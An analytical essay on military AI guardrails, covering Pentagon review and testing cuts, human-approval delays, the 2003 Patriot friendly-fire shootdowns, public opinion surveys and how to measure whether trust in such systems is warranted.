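Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, likewise call the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy". Their best example is a programme that used AI to help command centres process large amounts of data. Soldiers, engineers and senior officials worked on it together from the start. They had a minimum working version in eighteen months, and the Pentagon deployed it around the world six months later.

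This shows that AI can spread fairly quickly in a department that has guardrails. But the program was decision support, which the senior review for autonomous weapons apparently doesn't cover, so its speed doesn't show that the review is quick. Plumb had also run the Pentagon's AI office, which led the program, and Horowitz's office had updated Directive 3000.09, so both have reason to think well of the system they helped build. They concede that worries about military uses of AI sometimes delay its wider adoption, though they think people worry because they misunderstand the existing safeguards.

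None of these writers says how long a senior review under Directive 3000.09 takes, though it is one of the most disputed guardrails in the debate. The delay its critics and defenders are arguing about could be three weeks or a year. Even an average review time would not show how much the review slows deployment. The real delay would be longer than the official one if companies avoid designing autonomous weapons because they dread the review, and shorter if most programmes finish the paperwork while they are still waiting for parts.

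### What happened when the Pentagon removed barriers

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy allowed waivers, which should have provided a test of the opponents' case. The Pentagon set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status by mid-August.

This counts against the idea that AI will arrive on time once the waivers are signed, but it doesn't show that the waivers were useless. Six months is a short time, the original deadline may have been unrealistic, and the projects might have been later still without the board. The Pentagon may also have held demonstrations in secret. Kane and Chaudhry think that many of the old barriers were overdue for removal, and that the shortage is now in staff, policy and the means to evaluate models. On 1 May the Pentagon went from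 one supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to test their products.

Ukraine is a better example of what removing checks can achieve. Steckler reports that testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told him that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it".

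That works well when a failure is cheap and obvious, as when a $500 drone falls out of the sky and its pilot picks up another. But if a munition mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher, the driver is the one harmed, and the operator may never learn of the mistake. Most Ukrainian drones also have a human pilot who can see the target, so the two-week approvals mainly concern whether the drone flies and resists jamming. The approvals are good evidence for lighter testing of cheap, piloted drones, but not of weapons that select their own targets.

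#### The cut to the operational test office

The Pentagon has reduced the office that oversees realistic trials. Congress set up the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because of the M-16's failures in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation, saying a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hampered rapid weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

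The office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and now has 30. Its list of weapons programmes to oversee shrank from 265 to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before officials removed about 90, but the letter's figures fit better because they differ by 92. There used to be about two programmes per civilian post and there are now nearly six, not counting military staff.

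Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or a merger. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told auditors that they were covering more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, which includes jamming. An office with too few people who understand jamming would have difficulty judging a munition meant to work without its radio link.

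The order also caused delays. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) gave officials seven days to end the office's contractor support. Work on one support contract then stopped, disrupting the staff's access to test data for about two months.

Many new systems may avoid this oversight through the Pentagon's fast track, the middle tier of acquisition, which skips some of the usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more fast-track programmes. By February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Staff told the GAO they worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid certain tests.

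The Pentagon has also proposed cutting the budget for operational testing. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows that Congress provided $336.1 million for fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon has requested $112.4 million for 2027. Over the same period, the total research and development budget would grow from $210 billion to $344 billion, so operational testing's share would fall from sixteen cents of every $100 to three. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to do its job, which gives Congress grounds to object.

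Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* accept that a smaller Pentagon test office could mean faster fielding. That is plausible where the office asked for tests that added little, but the law still requires weapons to be tested in the field. If programmes still need the office's approval, its overworked staff of thirty may take longer to give it.

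### What a check costs each time someone uses the system

Once a system is in service, the relevant delay is the time between finding a target and striking it. Steckler reports that US pilots waited about five minutes for permission to strike in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Both waits predate today's AI models, and most of the difference between them came from commanders and their rules of engagement. Requiring human approval therefore doesn't determine how long the delay will be.

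Review also requires enough staff to keep up with the targets. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets a day, about as many as US forces struck on the first day of the Iran campaign, and a team spends 15 minutes reviewing each one. The reviews would take 250 hours a day, so the headquarters would need 11 teams on duty around the clock. With three people in a team and three eight-hour shifts a day, that requires 99 people, plus some to cover illness and leave.

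For a large air campaign, 99 people is not many, though experienced targeting lawyers may be scarce. Four teams on duty could handle the campaign's average pace of over 300 strikes a day. Steckler cites a book on the Maven software in which an intelligence official said that adding Claude had raised the system's capacity to 5,000 targets a day. Reviewing that many would take 53 teams on duty, or 477 people. At some point, it is reasonable to ask whether the army needs so many targets.

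With enough teams working in parallel, reviewing 1,000 targets a day delays each one by 15 minutes. With slightly too few teams, the delay grows every day. Ten teams can review 960 targets a day, which leaves 40 unreviewed. After ten days there are 400 in the queue, and a new target has to wait ten hours. One more team would have prevented the queue, but a commander who sees it might conclude that human review is too slow to use.

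A 15-minute delay for review matters more when the target can move. An army can review a bridge or a headquarters building weeks before a war, so the review doesn't take time during battle, though somebody still has to confirm shortly before the strike that the building hasn't become a school. A truck with a rocket launcher may drive off during the review. If such trucks leave at random and stay for an hour on average, about 22 percent will be gone after 15 minutes, compared with about 4 percent if they stay for six hours on average. A commander could then decide whether preventing mistakes is worth letting that many launchers escape.

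Hiring more reviewers doesn't help in a missile attack. If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometres away and the missile travels at 300 metres a second, the crew has 50 seconds to respond. Eleven teams can examine eleven missiles at once, but each team still needs 15 minutes. A defence system that can act in seconds therefore needs longer testing before fielding.

### Records that would show which delay matters most

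The Pentagon could measure how long its guardrails delay deployment by recording when each stage began and ended for every AI system, including contracting, software approval, manufacturing, testing, senior review and training. The record would also need to show what else was unfinished at each point. For example, a five-month senior review would delay deployment by five months if finished munitions sat in a warehouse the whole time, but not at all if the munitions were still on the assembly line when the review ended.

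The board that grants waivers could publish the number of days each waiver saved. To get much better evidence than one missed deadline provides, it could also randomly choose half of a group of similar, low-risk projects, waive a requirement for them, and see whether they reached troops sooner than the rest.

To judge the benefits of testing, the Pentagon would have to count the serious faults that each kind of test found and those that emerged only after the weapon was in service. If testers found 18 faults in a group of weapons and troops later found two more, the tests caught 90 percent of the faults known so far. A rate of 10 percent would mean the tests need improving, however long they took. For checks on individual strikes, the Pentagon would also have to log how long each strike was delayed and how often the target got away.

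The Pentagon's test office published unclassified annual reports on the problems it found in major weapons. By 31 July 2026, the Pentagon had removed all of them from the test office's website, according to Senator Warren's office.

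## Do guardrails make people trust military AI, and should they?

Without those reports, outsiders have less evidence of whether a weapon works, and may judge it instead by visible guardrails, such as an official's signature or a promise that a person approves every strike. Supporters of guardrails expect trust to lead to wider use. Schraagen (2024) similarly argues in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* that people don't trust algorithms that can't explain themselves, and so don't use them even where they would help.

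At least four groups have to trust a military AI system. An operator shows trust by accepting the system's label without checking it, and a commander by letting a unit use the system or letting it fire without asking first. Voters show it by tolerating the system's use, and allies by lending bases, aircraft and intelligence to operations that depend on it. One group can trust a system too much while another loses trust in it. In the 2003 Iraq war, American missile crews trusted their software too much, and about two weeks in, their superiors trusted it so little that they took away the crews' authority to fire.

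### When more trust does harm

Suppose target-recognition software is right 95 percent of the time in open desert and 70 percent in a city. Analysts use it on 1,000 vehicles in each place, so it mislabels 50 in the desert and 300 in the city. They have time to check 400 of the 2,000 labels, perhaps by asking for another drone pass, and checking a wrong label always reveals the mistake.

If they trust the software equally in both places, they check 200 labels in each and find about 10 mistakes in the desert and 60 in the city. If they know the software is weaker in the city and make all 400 checks there, they find about 120 mistakes, 50 more for the same amount of work.

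If the software passes an official review and the analysts hear only that it passed, they might feel reassured and halve their checks, to 100 in each place. They would then find about 35 mistakes instead of 70, even if the review was honest and thorough. If the reviewers also gave them the two accuracy figures, the analysts could move their checks to the city.

Too little trust also causes errors. An analyst who labels vehicles unaided might be right 85 percent of the time in both the desert and the city. Ignoring the software would then mean 100 more wrong labels per thousand in the desert, while obeying it would mean 150 more per thousand in the city. A guardrail that makes people trust the software more everywhere would therefore reduce errors in the desert but increase them in the city.

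### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army had a similar problem with Patriot, its main defence against missiles and aircraft. A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects and its software classifies them. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless the operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, recalls that the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each interception. The Army was pleased with Patriot after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of relying on automation, but says it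 had no effect.

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army conceded in a briefing that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had atrophied, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

#### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic "friend or foe" query, got no reply, and fired an interceptor that killed both airmen on the jet.

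The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, describes a chain of failures. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from all over the world, not just the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The jet's transponder should have answered the battery's identification query, but it had a fault that the pilots didn't know about. A second type of query might still have identified the jet, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

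The crew therefore had little information besides the symbol. According to the British inquiry, they had about a minute to decide, though *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

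US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The battery had a human crew, an identification check and rules on when to fire, but none of these safeguards caught the software's mistake.

#### The Navy F/A-18

Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby as a safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference led the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile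 and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

The official inquiry put more of the blame on the soldiers. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it concluded that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary didn't explain how. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings. An Army board also recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because he believed the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

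CNAS describes humans as "in the loop" in both shootdowns. If Hawley's account of the second is right, the person in the loop gave an order without realising it would fire the missile.

#### Trust in the wrong conditions

Patriot deserved a lot of trust against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas during the invasion, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for this war, in which friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

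How much a crew should trust an alarm depends on the ratio of friendly flights to missiles. As a hypothetical example, if the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false alarms. Nearly a third of all alarms would then be false if there were nine real missiles, but only 1 percent if there were 400. A crew that rightly trusted every alarm during the 400-missile attack would be wrong to do so when there were only nine.

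### Did the accidents cost more than caution would have?

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. CNAS calls the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns themselves. Supporters of guardrails take the episode as evidence that failures hold back military technology more than caution does.

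The record supports only part of that lesson. Commanders did quickly stop relying on Patriot, but it launched nothing more during the invasion partly because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. It was luck that the restriction prevented no interceptions. If a missile had hit a crowded base while a crew waited for permission to fire, people would now cite Patriot as a warning against too much caution.

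The Army didn't abandon the weapon either. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to remain the main US air and missile defence well into the future, and more than a decade later the Army was still upgrading it, with new software meant partly to improve identification. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported that Patriot interceptors hit all nine of their targets in flight tests in fiscal 2016. But Patriot crews had lost the freedom to fire, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still held authority over every Patriot shot.

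Continued use doesn't prove that the Army had solved the problem. The Army changed the training, taught crews to question the software's classifications and added oversight to firing decisions. But when it tested new Patriot software in 2006, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent", Hawley wrote in his 2007 report. He was still describing similar incidents in tests ten years later.

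The effect of more caution is also hard to judge, because nobody fought the same war with better-trained crews and narrower criteria. Those measures would probably have done little harm in battle, since neither makes a crew wait longer to fire at a real missile. The case therefore supports a narrower lesson, that after an accident commanders may impose a much cruder limit than the one that would have prevented it. One weapon in one short war can't show how often that happens, or whether losing the use of a weapon usually outweighs the time that reviews take.

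### What the public accepts

In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 in each of nine countries, for Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The researchers chose the uses to vary in lethality and in how much the machine does by itself:

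| Category | Not lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying possible targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

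In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones. The gap was widest in the European countries and smaller in China and Taiwan. Among the lethal uses, decision support got the most approval. The fully autonomous lethal system got the lowest rating of all six uses in every country. People in most countries still leaned slightly towards accepting it, and its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89).

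People's general opinion of AI predicted their answers best. For each additional point of agreement that AI benefits society, average support for the six uses was 0.45 points higher. For each additional point on a scale of willingness to use military force, it was 0.17 points higher. Moral opposition to machines that kill was almost unrelated to average support, though respondents who felt it more strongly rated the autonomous system lower. Respondents who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that such people may want their own country to have a dangerous technology if rivals will have it, but the survey can't test this.

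These results suggest that the public cares about human control mainly when machines kill. They don't show how much support a human approver adds, because the six uses differ in other ways. For example, a person might prefer the evacuation routes to the attack options because evacuation saves lives. The researchers also asked what people found appropriate, which isn't the same as trust, since someone can distrust a weapon and still want the army to have it.

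The survey also predates the US campaign against Iran and the strike on the school in Minab, so opinion may have changed.

The strong link between people's views of military AI and their general opinion of AI is worrying because it suggests their trust may not be warranted. A voter who has had good experiences with a chatbot has learned nothing about whether a munition can distinguish a launcher from a milk tanker. If the public's view of weapons mostly follows its view of consumer technology, support could rise without any weapon becoming safer, or fall after a scandal unrelated to the armed forces.

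### What soldiers say and what they do

A survey experiment could measure whether human oversight raises officers' trust. Researchers would describe the same drone to every officer, tell a random half that a person must approve each strike, and compare the two groups' trust ratings. If the average on a seven-point scale were 4.6 among officers told about the approval rule and 3.8 among the rest, oversight would have raised stated trust by 0.8 points.

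How much people say they trust a system is a poor guide to how they use it. An officer might rate a drone highly and never launch it because the unit has no trained operators. Another might express serious doubts about an AI system and still accept every label it produces at three in the morning, with 200 left to review.

Soldiers' behavior is more informative. The West Point cadets followed the AI more often when the researchers described it as extensively tested, though its advice was no better. This is direct evidence that a guardrail's reputation can affect future officers' decisions, although the guardrail in this case was testing, not human oversight.

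### Reassurance without improvement

The cadets' result supports critics' objection to human approvers that a guardrail can make people feel safer while changing nothing. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, two scientists at a British defence laboratory, discusses this problem as "nominal human control". In such cases, an army includes a person mainly to satisfy a policy, or to take the blame when something goes wrong, but that person has too little time, understanding or power to affect the outcome.

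They list six things that determine how much control a person really has, each of which is a matter of degree:

- freedom to choose among the possible actions;
- a way to change what the system does;
- enough time to decide and act;
- an accurate understanding of the situation;
- an understanding of the system, including the quality of its information;
- the ability to predict how it will behave.

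The crew that shot down the Tornado had the first two, since they could have held their fire. But they had little time and a poor view of the situation, and they didn't know how easily the software could mistake a descending jet for a missile. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready could also have left them on standby, but apparently didn't foresee what the order would do. An inspector who checked only that a human was present would have approved both arrangements.

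For years, Hawley saw officials say that automated air defences met the requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. He writes that they said so even when it meant little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Reassurance can sometimes do good even if the guardrail adds no safety. If soldiers refuse to switch on a sound missile defence, and a ceremonial approval step persuades them to use it, the step may save lives. Hawley himself warns that crews who supervise too closely can fail to cope with a large missile attack. But officials could add the same step to a bad system and persuade people just as well. Soldiers who later learned that the step was ceremonial would have good reason to doubt the next guardrail, even one that worked.

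A public promise of human control carries the same risk. The nine-country survey suggests that people most dislike removing the human from lethal decisions, so a government has a strong incentive to keep one visibly in place. Giving that person more time and better information costs money and slows decisions, and voters can't easily see whether a government has done it. A government could make its promise more credible by publishing how many proposed strikes its approvers reject and how often tests show those rejections were right.

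### Do allies need to see oversight?

The War on the Rocks essay warns that an army that removes its restraint through automation could lose partners. It argues that democracies will never beat authoritarian states at using force without limits, and that allied governments should agree now on which judgments humans must keep making.

Part of this is persuasive. A government that lends an airbase shares the blame for what the aircraft do, and it can defend a bad strike more easily if it can explain how the mistake happened. The War on the Rocks essay cites the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, where investigators were able to reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. They couldn't have done that if software had nominated the target in a way nobody could trace. So allies have a practical reason to want good records, whatever they think about autonomous weapons.

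But the essay offers no evidence that allies have withheld help because of weak oversight. The Tornado case fits its argument poorly, because Britain stayed in the coalition after an American system with poor human control killed two British airmen. The Ministry of Defence praised the "excellent co-operation" of the US Army, whose investigators shared information, and the British inquiry asked for better transponders and closer coordination. Allies may be able to forgive a serious failure if they get an honest account of it. But Britain was an unusually committed partner and already at war, and a government still deciding whether to join might have reacted differently.

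Allies also cooperate for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as a shared enemy or dependence on American weapons. Oversight may matter most to allies that are free to refuse, in wars that their voters already dislike. Researchers could test this by studying requests for bases, overflight and intelligence, and searching parliamentary records for governments that gave poor oversight as their reason for refusing. They would also need to count the governments that had the same doubts and helped anyway.

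### How to tell whether trust is warranted

To create warranted trust, a guardrail must improve the system or give people accurate information about it. People must then rely on the system more where it works and less where it doesn't. A survey that finds higher average trust can't show that either condition has been met.

An exercise could. Researchers would give similar units the same target-recognition software, with the accuracy from the desert and city example, and vary only what each unit hears about its review. They would then count how often analysts accept labels without checking. The results might look like this:

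| What the unit hears | Accepted unchecked in the desert | Accepted unchecked in the city |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a review | 80% | 80% |
| "The software passed" | 90% | 90% |
| Its accuracy in each place | 95% | 40% |

On these invented figures, hearing that the software passed raises average trust the most and leaves more mistakes unchecked in both places. The accuracy figures lower average trust from 80 to 67.5 percent but make it match the software's accuracy much more closely, so a researcher who measured only average trust would recommend the wrong guardrail.

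The researchers could add a fourth group, which is told that the software passed a review that actually examined nothing. If those analysts trusted the software as much as the second group did, their trust would come from hearing that it had passed, whatever the quality of the review. Because this test deceives the analysts, it should be run in an exercise without live weapons, and the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards.

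Hawley's advice for Patriot crews suggests another version to test. He thinks trust has to grow gradually from experience and always depends on the situation, so crews should practise on hard cases until they learn when the system needs a closer look. One group of units could get that practice while another got only the accuracy figures. Six months later, researchers could move both groups to an unfamiliar place, such as a port in fog, and see which slowed down and started checking.
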